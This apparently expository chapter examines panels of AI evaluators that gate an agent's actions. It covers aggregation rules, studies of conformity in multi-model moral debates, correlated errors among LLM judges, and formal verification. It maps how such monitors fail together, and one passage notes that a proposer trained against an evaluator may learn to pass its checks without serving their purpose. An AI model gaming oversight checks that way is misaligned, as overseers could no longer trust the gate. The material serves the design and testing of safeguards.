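A strict priority is less drastic than a veto because it always leaves an option. The system chooses the best option according to the most important evaluator and consults the next one only to break ties. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) orders moral theories this way. In its example, the best plan is to steal insulin under utilitarianism but to wait under a theory with an absolute prohibition, so the plan chosen depends on which theory ranks higher. Theories may also share a rank, but then the system needs another method to decide between them.

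With finely graded scores, ties are so rare that evaluators below the top rank almost never affect the decision. If harm comes first, the hospital chooses A, and would still choose A if its advantage on harm were a hundredth of a point and its fairness score were 0. If fairness comes first, the hospital chooses B. It can never choose C, because no evaluator ranks C first. Strict priority makes sense when the top concern outweighs any amount of the others, but few people think a hundredth of a point of expected harm does.

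Many designs, including the governor, therefore use vetoes to rule out the worst options and then weigh the rest. In the hospital example, vetoing any option with a score below 3 and then summing the scores picks B. Removing A also makes the sum more stable, since B still beats C by 25 to 22 if the harm scale doubles.

### Which compromises people endorse

Researchers can also ask people which results they find acceptable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum with the Nash product, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. Despite the name, this is a different rule from Nash voting. In one of their scenarios, a health department can reduce the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size:

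| Proposal | Savings for each group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum, but it leaves one group with almost nothing. Multiplying the numbers instead puts proposal three first, because a very low number for any group pulls the whole product down.

Moore and colleagues asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" in scenarios where the two rules disagreed. When shown only the numbers, people chose the product's answer in 116 of 216 responses (54%) and the sum's answer in 37 (17%). When also shown charts, between 67% and 76% chose the product's answer, even when the chart displayed each proposal's sum as an area. The charts probably made the task clearer. In scenarios where the two rules agreed, 42% of responses without charts matched the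 shared answer, compared with at least 64% of those with charts. People also preferred the product's answers to those of a rule based only on the worst-off group.

These results count against using the sum by default, but the choice of rule often makes no difference. The two rules disagreed in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of moral dilemmas and the values relevant to them, and in only 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars. In the hospital example, B ranks first under both rules. Its product is 216, compared with 180 for C and 126 for A.

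An advantage of the product is that doubling the harm scale doubles every option's total, so the order stays the same. But the order does depend on where each scale starts. If the safety evaluator scored every option three points lower, B would still win under the sum, but C would win under the product. Moore and colleagues also note that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the product is too conservative.

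The wording may also have favored the product, since "best compromise" suggests that everyone should get something. People might have answered differently if asked which proposal was right. The scenarios concerned savings, waiting times and years of life for groups of patients. People who want every group to get a share of a health budget may not think every moral theory should get a share of a decision, especially if they believe one of the theories is wrong.

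## How discussion between evaluators changes their verdicts

In many panels, the evaluators discuss a case before they give the verdicts that a voting rule or veto combines, and this discussion can change the result. Zohny's two ADEPT debates differed in who sat on the panel. Other researchers have kept the members the same and changed the interaction protocol, which sets who speaks when and who sees whose verdict.

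### Three protocols

In a simultaneous protocol, all the evaluators judge the case at once, without seeing each other's answers. If they disagree, the orchestrator shows each of them the others' verdicts and reasons, and they all answer again.

In a turn-by-turn (round-robin) protocol, the evaluators answer in a fixed order. The second evaluator reads the first one's verdict before giving its own.

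In a supervisor-led protocol, a supervisor model questions the evaluators one at a time and gives each a summary of the others' answers. The evaluators don't see each other's messages.

Suppose the hospital's harm evaluator recommends giving the bed to the patient who would benefit most, and the fairness evaluator, judging alone, would object. Under the simultaneous protocol, the fairness evaluator records its objection before it reads the other evaluators' verdicts. If the evaluators take turns and the harm evaluator goes first, the fairness evaluator might agree instead of objecting. With a supervisor, the harm evaluator receives the objection only through the supervisor's summary.

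### Which model gives way

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compares the first two protocols on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. The researchers chose the posts that had divided human commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say they needed more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to put finding the correct verdict first and not to switch to an incorrect one just to reach consensus.

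The simultaneous debates, each between two models, went like this:

| Pair | Agreed in the first round | Dilemmas in which each model revised its first verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

Between 9.4% and 17.4% of the debates ended without consensus.

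The revision rates understate how one-sided some of the debates were, because they include dilemmas on which the models agreed from the start. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas. Gemini revised its verdict in 412 of them, and GPT-4.1 in six.

GPT-4.1 therefore had far more influence on the outcome than an equal partner would. In the first round it blamed only the other party in about 80% of dilemmas, while Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. After the debates, the agreed verdicts largely followed GPT-4.1's pattern. The experiment did not show that its verdicts were better. A panel of evaluators running on different models could end up with the moral leanings of whichever model is least likely to revise its answer.

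### Speaking order

When the models took turns, how often they agreed depended heavily on which spoke first. If Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. In the reverse order, only about 40% did, well below the 66.1% for simultaneous answers, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree with it. Gemini mostly agreed with whichever model it followed.

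When all three models took turns, almost every debate reached consensus, but the verdict could depend on the order in which they spoke. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, over 70% of dilemmas ended with only the other party being blamed. That effect disappeared when Claude went second.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies that could explain these results. Inertia is a model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from the previous round. Conformity is its tendency to give a verdict that is already on the table. They estimated both with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict v a score:

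Score of v = the model's general preference for v + the dilemma's pull towards v + α × (1 if the model gave v in the previous round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (number of times v was given in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (number of times v has been given in this round)

Here α measures inertia, and γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity. A higher score means a higher probability of choosing v. The estimates are easier to read as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect:

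| Model | Inertia | Conformity to earlier rounds | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would otherwise have a 20% chance of blaming both parties. If another model has just given that verdict in the same round, the chance rises to about 70%. Claude's chance of blaming both parties barely changes when another model has just done so.

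GPT-4.1 thus has both the highest inertia and the highest conformity within a round. The timing of the other model's verdict may explain this. In a simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 has already given a verdict when it reads the opposing one, and it usually keeps its own. When it speaks second, it reads the other model's verdict before giving its own, and it usually agrees. A tester who saw only the simultaneous debates would have concluded that GPT-4.1 resists influence.

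DeepSeek-V3.2 had even higher inertia than GPT-4.1, but when another model gave a verdict, the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one in that round were halved. The small Llama 3.1 8B revised its verdict more often than any other model, yet 28% to 31% of its debates ended without consensus. A model can revise often without reaching agreement because it can move to a third position or swap positions with its opponent.

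The researchers ran each debate only once, so the result for a single dilemma could easily differ in a rerun. The averages over 1,000 dilemmas are much more reliable.

### Changing the instructions

Designers might hope to correct these tendencies with better instructions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen tried two alternatives in simultaneous debates. One gave consensus the same importance as correctness, and the other told each model to concentrate on convincing its opponent. The share of debates without consensus changed as follows:

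| Pair | Original | Consensus equally important | Convince the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

According to the paper's text, consensus did not rise under the first alternative, but in these figures it rose in both pairs with GPT-4.1. All three models revised their verdicts more often. The increase was sharpest for GPT-4.1, which was still the least flexible of the three. Deleting the paragraph about goals had no effect on revisions. Telling the models to emphasise empathy made them appeal to it more often but did not much change how the debates went.

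A designer can raise or lower agreement by editing a sentence or two of the evaluators' instructions. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini agree on 93% of cases instead of 83%, the instructions cause at least part of the increase, as with Chang's DIKE and ERIS.

Instructions can also change verdicts before any discussion starts. As a baseline, the researchers asked each model to judge the same dilemmas alone, three times. Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it had seen another model's answer. GPT-4.1 and Claude changed much less. The solo and debate prompts differ in several ways, so the expectation of a debate may not be the only cause.

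### Groups of six

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a group's answers can be predicted from its members' answers. It used six models, most of them small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model rated its agreement with each of 90 moral statements 12 times, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about harming people for a greater good, and others were about making sacrifices for strangers. Then groups of six agents rated the same statements over four rounds of turn-by-turn discussion. Some groups were six copies of one model, and others had one agent from each model.

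Models answering alone received the same prompt as those in groups, including the statement that they were in a group. The first speaker in each group gave answers that closely matched those of models answering alone, so later differences probably came from the discussion.

Erisken and colleagues rightly concluded that individual answers do not reliably predict group answers, but the size of the gap varies a lot. If groups and individuals answered alike, a randomly chosen group answer would be higher than a randomly chosen individual answer 50% of the time, counting ties as half. The published test statistics imply that in 11 of the 12 comparisons for groups of copies of one model, whichever kind of answer tended to be higher was higher at most 58% of the time. The figure was 71% for Llama with reworded statements and 76% for mixed groups on statements about harm. The average of individual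 answers would therefore predict the answers of most groups of copies fairly well, but would poorly predict those of the mixed groups, which are closer to a panel built from several models.

The significance tests make the differences look more certain than they are. They count all six agents' final answers separately, even though the agents had usually converged on one answer by then. Some groups gave more answers near the ends of the scale than their members did alone, so discussion could turn a mild preference into a strong one.

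Discussion did not remove the models' sensitivity to wording. The researchers reversed each statement and its rating scale, so that the same number was meant to express the same view. One statement called it morally correct to cause extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions. The reversed version called it morally correct to let the millions suffer instead. Most models' answers about harm shifted a great deal, sometimes crossing neutral, and the groups' answers shifted too. Part of this shift may come from a flaw in the test, since someone who thinks both actions are wrong would disagree with both statements and appear inconsistent. A panel's designer should still check that rewording a case leaves the verdict unchanged, because adding members won't ensure it.

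### A shift towards accepting harm

Discussion can shift the verdicts of identical models in a consistent direction, even when their opinions differ only by chance. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested six models by having copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in pairs and threes for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement.

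In dilemmas where someone must directly harm one person to help more people, such as pushing a man to save five, groups of models rated the harm as more acceptable than the same models did alone. The odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch. With GPT-4.1, the shift appeared only in groups of three.

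Human groups shift in the same direction. Keshmirian and colleagues cite evidence that people in groups become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models became either less sensitive to moral rules or more impartial between strangers and friends. For a hospital, testing its harm evaluator alone isn't enough, because the evaluator might reject a plan in every solo test and accept it after discussion with two copies of itself.

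### Citing the group as a reason

In MAEBE, each agent gave a one-sentence reason for its answer, and another language model sorted the reasons into categories. One category, "peer pressure", covered agents that changed position because of what the others thought. In groups made up of copies of one model, it accounted for about 63% of the relevant answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 43% from Llama and 0.2% from Gemini, compared with 31% in mixed groups.

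Some caution is warranted with these figures because the cues for the category include "others make a good point", which could be a legitimate reason to change one's mind. The researchers also chose the prompt so that most groups would converge.

Agents with a supervisor did not consistently give the reasons typical of the supervisor's model, nor did they blend those reasons with their own. When Erisken and colleagues instructed the supervisor to talk the agents out of their first answers, the share of peer-pressure reasons rose from 28.5% to 43.9%, while excessive deference to the supervisor stayed at 0.3%.

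One published transcript shows that agents can converge on a score that doesn't fit their arguments. They were judging the statement that people in a survival situation have a duty to share food equally with a stranger. The first-round scores were 4, or neutral. In the second round, Llama moved to 5, "slightly agree", and the supervisor summarised its view for the next agent. Qwen, Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek then also gave a 5. But the agents' reasons still put one's own survival first, which is a reason to disagree with the statement.

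### Personas in debate

The models in these experiments had no assigned ethical roles, unlike the members of a panel such as ADEPT. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models detailed personas, though not ethical theories. They built 500 personas from combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and used 131 relationship dilemmas on which human judges were evenly split. Two personas that disagreed about a dilemma took turns arguing for up to five rounds and, after each turn, rated who was more to blame. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

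Ideology and personality had the strongest effects on both the first verdict and the debate. Libertarian personas reached consensus most often, while authoritarian ones debated longer and agreed less often. Personas low in openness or agreeableness also agreed less often, but when they did agree, it was more likely to be on the verdict they had started with.

If the designer of a panel with ethical roles describes the Kantian as rigid and the care ethicist as warm and open-minded, the Kantian may win more arguments because of its assigned temperament. Testers could swap the two temperaments while keeping the theories the same and see whether the outcomes change.

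The models also became more confident in their ratings during the debates, whether or not they had changed them. A confidence score taken after a discussion may therefore be a poor measure of how strong the case for a verdict is.

Unlike the blame-assignment study, this experiment found no significant effect of speaking order on consensus or confidence. This is probably because both personas gave a verdict before the debate, so neither had seen the other's view when it first answered. The studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested whether order changed how often the personas agreed, so it could still have affected which side won.

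### Debate and voting on factual questions

Much of the enthusiasm for debate comes from studies that use questions with known answers, where researchers can count how often a group is right. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared ways of ending a discussion between three agents based on Llama 3. Under consensus rules, the agents talked until enough of them agreed on one answer. Under voting rules, they talked for several rounds and then voted on the proposed answers.

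With the 8B model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 percentage points on knowledge tests, while voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning tests. Voting's lead on reasoning tests ranged from 0.2 points on a set of multi-step questions to 26.4 on murder mysteries.

The agents talked under both kinds of rule, so this comparison doesn't show whether discussion itself helps. A cleaner test would have the same three agents vote without talking. Some other results suggest that less discussion may be better. On the multi-step questions, accuracy fell slightly as Kaesberg and colleagues added rounds of discussion before the vote, and rose slightly as they added agents. Results improved by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted its own answer before reading the others', and by up to 7.4% with a method that also limited communication.

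There are good reasons not to apply these accuracy figures to moral questions. An agent that miscounts the suspects in a murder mystery can check its count once another agent points out the error. But there may be no error to find when a fairness evaluator objects to an allocation that a harm evaluator approves. A discussion that ends their disagreement may remove the information the panel was built to provide.

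Models may also revise moral and factual answers differently. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models arguments for positions at various distances from their own on a seven-point scale. On moral dilemmas, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when the other position was one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away. On factual questions, three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance. The factual part had only 17 questions, so this result is suggestive at most.

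### Newer models

The blame-assignment study and MAEBE used only models from 2025 or earlier. The debates between GPT-4.1, Claude and Gemini included no reasoning models, meaning models that work through a problem before answering. A limited search found no replication of either study on 2026 models.

Wang and Koch come closest to testing how discussion changes evaluators' verdicts. In one of their experiments, a model judged a dilemma, read arguments from three copies of itself that had been assigned positions, and judged again. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max. The two least capable models steadily lost confidence in their first answer as more copies opposed it. The other five held on to theirs as long as one copy took their side, and three of them were most confident when they had one ally against two opponents. When all three copies disagreed,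 the more capable models gave up their first answer in 41.5% of cases, and the two weaker ones did so in 91.5%.

This suggests that newer models may be harder to sway, but not uniformly. Under unanimous opposition, GPT-5.4's confidence in its first answer fell by 38 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose by 25. The more capable models also include GPT-4o from 2024, so release date alone doesn't explain the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would adopt the first verdict it reads when it speaks second, because each model had already answered before it read the arguments.

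### What agreement is evidence of

Suppose three evaluators answer a yes-or-no question, and each gives the answer that a careful ethics committee would give 80% of the time. If they judge independently, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. If the second and third evaluators copy the first, the panel is always unanimous and right only 80% of the time. A reader who sees only the final verdicts can't tell these panels apart.

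Agreement on reasons is slightly better evidence than agreement on the verdict alone. In the blame-assignment study, the values that two models appealed to overlapped more after they resolved a disagreement. The overlap grew much less in debates that stayed unresolved. This could mean that one model persuaded the other, or that one model adopted the other's verdict and then wrote an explanation to match.

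If each evaluator's verdict is recorded before any discussion, agreement among those first verdicts can't come from copying, although it can still come from a shared mistake. Testers can also use the record to measure how often discussion changes a verdict, in which direction, and which evaluator usually gives way. In the hospital, the clinician could still see a fairness objection that disappears after the discussion, and the gate could refer any case where discussion reversed the first majority.

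A revised verdict can be better than the first. If the safety evaluator points out that a patient's record is out of date, the harm evaluator should change its score. A designer can require an evaluator to name the new fact or argument when it revises a verdict, and a person can then check whether the fact is true. This is easier than judging from a transcript whether an evaluator was persuaded or merely went along with the others.

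The simultaneous protocol automatically records each evaluator's verdict before discussion. To get the same record, a turn-by-turn panel needs an extra model call for each evaluator after the first. Given Gemini's behaviour in the blame-assignment study, the request for a first verdict should probably not mention that a debate will follow.

Designers should also consider whether to show an evaluator its own recorded verdict during the discussion. Wang and Koch told models that they had previously given an answer other than the one they preferred. GPT-4o then favoured the attributed answer over its own in 90% of cases, Qwen-3.7-Max in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 12%. An error in the record could therefore change an evaluator's verdict, and even an accurate record might make it less willing to correct a mistake. The orchestrator can avoid both problems by keeping the first verdicts for the gate and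 the auditors, and showing the evaluators only the arguments.

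## Shared errors and false alarms

Evaluators can make the same mistakes even if they never see each other's verdicts, and giving more of them a veto adds false alarms. A designer can calculate how much protection a second or third evaluator adds and how many more false alarms it causes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for adding judges is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out its assumptions:

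- There are two options, one of them correct, and every judge picks one.
- Every judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is above 1/2.
- The judges vote independently.
- The number of judges is odd, and the majority decides.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of judges and approaches 1 as the group grows. With three judges, the majority is right if all three or exactly two of them are:

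Probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Suppose three judges make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, the majority is right 90.1% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate. For example, the majority of three judges who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35.2% of the time.

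A majority is also less reliable when the vote is close. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8–6. By the same formula, the majority in a 2–1 vote is right 70% of the time, no better than a single adviser.

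Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are in basic tension. Judges become competent by studying the evidence, but if they all study the same evidence, anything misleading in it can mislead them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that larger groups are more reliable but reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

### When any evaluator can block

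The theorem concerns majority votes, but in many gates any one evaluator can veto an action, so a wrongful action gets through only if every evaluator misses it. If three evaluators each miss 10% of wrongful actions and their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1% of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that half the time the evaluators share a single draw. Something about the case, such as an out-of-date patient record, ties their verdicts together, so they all catch the action or all miss it. If s is the share of such cases and m is each evaluator's miss rate, then:

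Probability that all three miss = s × m + (1 − s) × m³

With s at 0.5, the chance that all three evaluators err is 5.05%, about 50 times what it would be if their errors were independent. If they always err together, the chance is 10%, and the second and third evaluators add nothing. In this simple model, s is also the correlation between any two evaluators' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide.

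The calculation assumes that all three evaluators check for the same wrongs, but evaluators with different briefs check for different ones. If a bed allocation is wrong only because it is unfair, the harm and safety evaluators are not looking for that problem. One of them might still stop the allocation through a false alarm, but the hospital would miss almost 10% of such allocations even if the three evaluators were completely independent.

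### The cost in false alarms

Suppose each evaluator also blocks 5% of acceptable actions. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the three blocks an acceptable action is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Wrongful actions are usually rare, so this adds up quickly. Among 10,000 proposed actions, of which 100 are wrongful, the results would be:

| System | Wrongful actions caught | Acceptable actions blocked |
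|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 90 | 495 |
| Three vetoes, independent errors | about 100 | 1,412 |
| Three vetoes, errors shared half the time | 95 | 953 |
| Three vetoes, errors always shared | 90 | 495 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 97 | 72 |

With independent vetoes, more than nine in ten blocked actions are acceptable. Adding two evaluators to the first catches about 10 more wrongful actions but blocks 917 more acceptable ones. That might be worthwhile if a block delays an action by a few seconds, but not if it leaves a patient without a bed. If the gate refers every blocked action to a clinician, she has about 1,500 cases to review.

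The table assumes that the evaluators share misses and false alarms equally often, but they may not. If they always missed the same wrongful actions but raised false alarms independently, the hospital would catch 90 wrongful actions, the same as with one evaluator, and block 1,412 acceptable ones, the same as with three fully independent evaluators.

A majority vote of three evaluators misses fewer problems and raises fewer false alarms than a single evaluator if their errors are independent. However, voting suits evaluators that all check for the same problems. If only the fairness evaluator looks for unfairness, the other two will usually outvote it.

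### How often language models err together

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly on questions with an answer key. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

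Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than it was, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. An evaluator that shares a proposer's misconceptions could approve bad proposals for the same reason.

Simple agreement is a poor measure of shared error, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

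CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach, so a CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than this. Among 130 models, CAPA was higher between more capable models, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, the Llama model scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

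Another way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual formula is:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

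Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o, but newer ones don't seem to be more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. On a general test set, their average accuracy was 92% and their error correlation was 0.56. On a safety test set, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. With three independent judges who were each 71% accurate, the majority would be right about 80% of the time, but this panel's majority was right only 68% of the time.

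Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. It doesn't predict joint misses either. With a correlation of 0.5, three evaluators count as 1.5 independent ones. If each misses 10%, 1.5 independent evaluators would miss about 3% together, but the shared-draw model gives 5.05%.

Models can also fail together because a case is hard. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on his main test, but a study of checks on AI agents could only narrow the share to between 32% and 62%. The cause matters to the designer because replacing one evaluator with another company's model won't help much if the case is too hard for both.

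### Personas on one model

The easiest way to make evaluators differ is to give one model several personas, as ADEPT does. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, who each judged whether evidence supported a claim. Their errors were strongly correlated, especially the advocate's and the expert's. Ji then rewrote the personas' instructions to try to improve the panel. One version of the sceptic raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points, though the evidence for this gain was weak. The panel still misjudged 49 of 120 test items under every version.

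Personas often change how readily a model objects rather than which problems it detects. In *SLMJury* (2026), a lenient persona made a small Llama model accept incorrect solutions that had plausible reasoning, and a strict persona made a small Phi model reject correct ones, but the best judges barely changed. A strict persona with a veto may therefore reduce misses, but much of that gain could come from objecting more often overall.

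Asking one model the same question repeatedly removes some random errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a model 300 claims with prepared evidence, and it judged 186 correctly. A vote of five answers from the same model, with the evidence in a different order each time, got 196 right. A procedure with separate roles for proposing and auditing findings got 195 right at a similar cost. In this test, separate roles improved accuracy no more than repetition did.

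### Different models

Using different models has helped most clearly in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models in different families. On one set of competition problems, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than panels that sampled one model repeatedly.

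The evidence is weaker for models that act as judges. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the auditor with a model from another family, the procedure's verdicts were no more reliable or independent of the judge's.

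Mixing strong and weak models reduced the overlap in errors much more. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. On the safety questions, a majority of all 11 models was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On the general set, the mixed panel was right 92% of the time, compared with 93% for those three. Giving weak models a veto would also be risky, because the small models were wrong on about a third of the general questions.

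*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how hard it can be to benefit from differences between models. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model reached 90.5%. A veto lets a single evaluator prevail, whether it is well informed or mistaken.

### Different methods and information

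The best evidence for diversity comes from combining a language model with a different kind of check. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested gates on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might take, 560 of which should have been blocked. One gate was a program with 174 text patterns for dangerous commands, and the others were language models.

| Pair of gates | Missed by each | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
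|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules did slightly worse than the second language model when tested alone, but when each was paired with the first model, the pair with the rules had only a quarter as many joint misses. Yang could not establish that the rules and the models were independent, and the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a field they were not written for. On another team's test set, the rules and the models missed considerably more of the same actions.

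Improving one evaluator does not necessarily improve the system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule program missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but panels of three language models already caught all the additional actions it blocked. A hospital would therefore learn more from running all its evaluators on the same labelled cases and counting the misses they share than from testing each one separately. Those counts may become inaccurate over time, because a proposer trained against an evaluator may learn to pass its checks without serving their purpose.

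Giving evaluators different information should also help. If the harm evaluator reads the ward's monitors and the safety evaluator reads patient records, an out-of-date record will mislead only the safety evaluator. These experiments did not test this, because Ji and Pavlíček's team gave all their evaluators the same evidence, and Yang's gates judged the same actions from their text.

### What counts as an error

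To measure a miss rate, someone must first decide which actions are wrongful. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. For a multiple-choice question, the answer key gives the correct option. Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people, so where they split 55 to 45, a judge that agreed with the 45 counted as wrong.

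According to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people consider it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while language models largely rate the two as equal. Few people would defend the models' verdict, so it is easy to call an error. Three evaluators that all made this error would not catch it.

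Other shared tendencies are harder to classify. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of American adults. Most models put more weight than the sample did on values associated with liberals and less on those associated with conservatives, and more capable models differed more from the sample. Whether this is a shared error depends on whether the average American is right. A tester who treated the sample's answers as correct would be measuring agreement with American opinion.

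One response is to test evaluators only on cases where people largely agree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which covers 1,618 real dilemmas, reports that models' judgements closely match people's in such cases. But good results there are weak evidence of how evaluators will perform on disputed cases, which are often the reason designers want several evaluators.

Testers can instead measure each evaluator against its own instructions. A Kantian evaluator that rejects a lie is then correct even if the utilitarian evaluator approves the lie, and a fairness evaluator errs only when it misapplies the hospital's policy. Testers can then measure error rates again, but those rates no longer show whether the policy is right. If the policy disadvantages a group of patients, evaluators that apply it perfectly will approve the same unfair allocations and still have an error rate of zero.

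Even when everyone agrees on which actions are wrongful, testers must decide how to count referrals to a person. One language model in Yang's study missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The lower figure applies only if someone is available to review the referrals and stop the action in time.

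## What can be proved or tested about an evaluator

Engineers check an evaluator by verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the system follows its written specification, and a mathematical proof can sometimes establish this for every case the specification covers. Validation means checking whether the specification and the resulting behaviour are right, which no proof can settle without someone's judgement of what is right.

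### Checking every possible run

An ordinary test runs a program on a sample of inputs. Model checking explores every run that a model of the program allows and checks whether a logical property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the checker produces a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure. The model has to be finite, so engineers usually simplify how it represents the world.

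Dennis and colleagues applied this method to Winfield's consequence engine, which simulates a robot's possible actions and compares their dangers. They rewrote it as an agent program, which stores its predictions and choices as explicit beliefs that the checker can read. The program has a table of how severe each outcome is and a priority order that puts humans before robots. It adds up the severity of each action's predicted outcomes for humans and keeps the actions with the lowest total. If several actions tie, it compares them by their outcomes for the robot.

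To test the engine by itself, the team gave it four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This makes 65,536 cases, and the checker covered them all. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. They proved similar theorems for the other outcomes, which together amount to a conditional guarantee:

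*Given these predictions and this ordering of outcomes, the engine never selects an action when a better one is available.*

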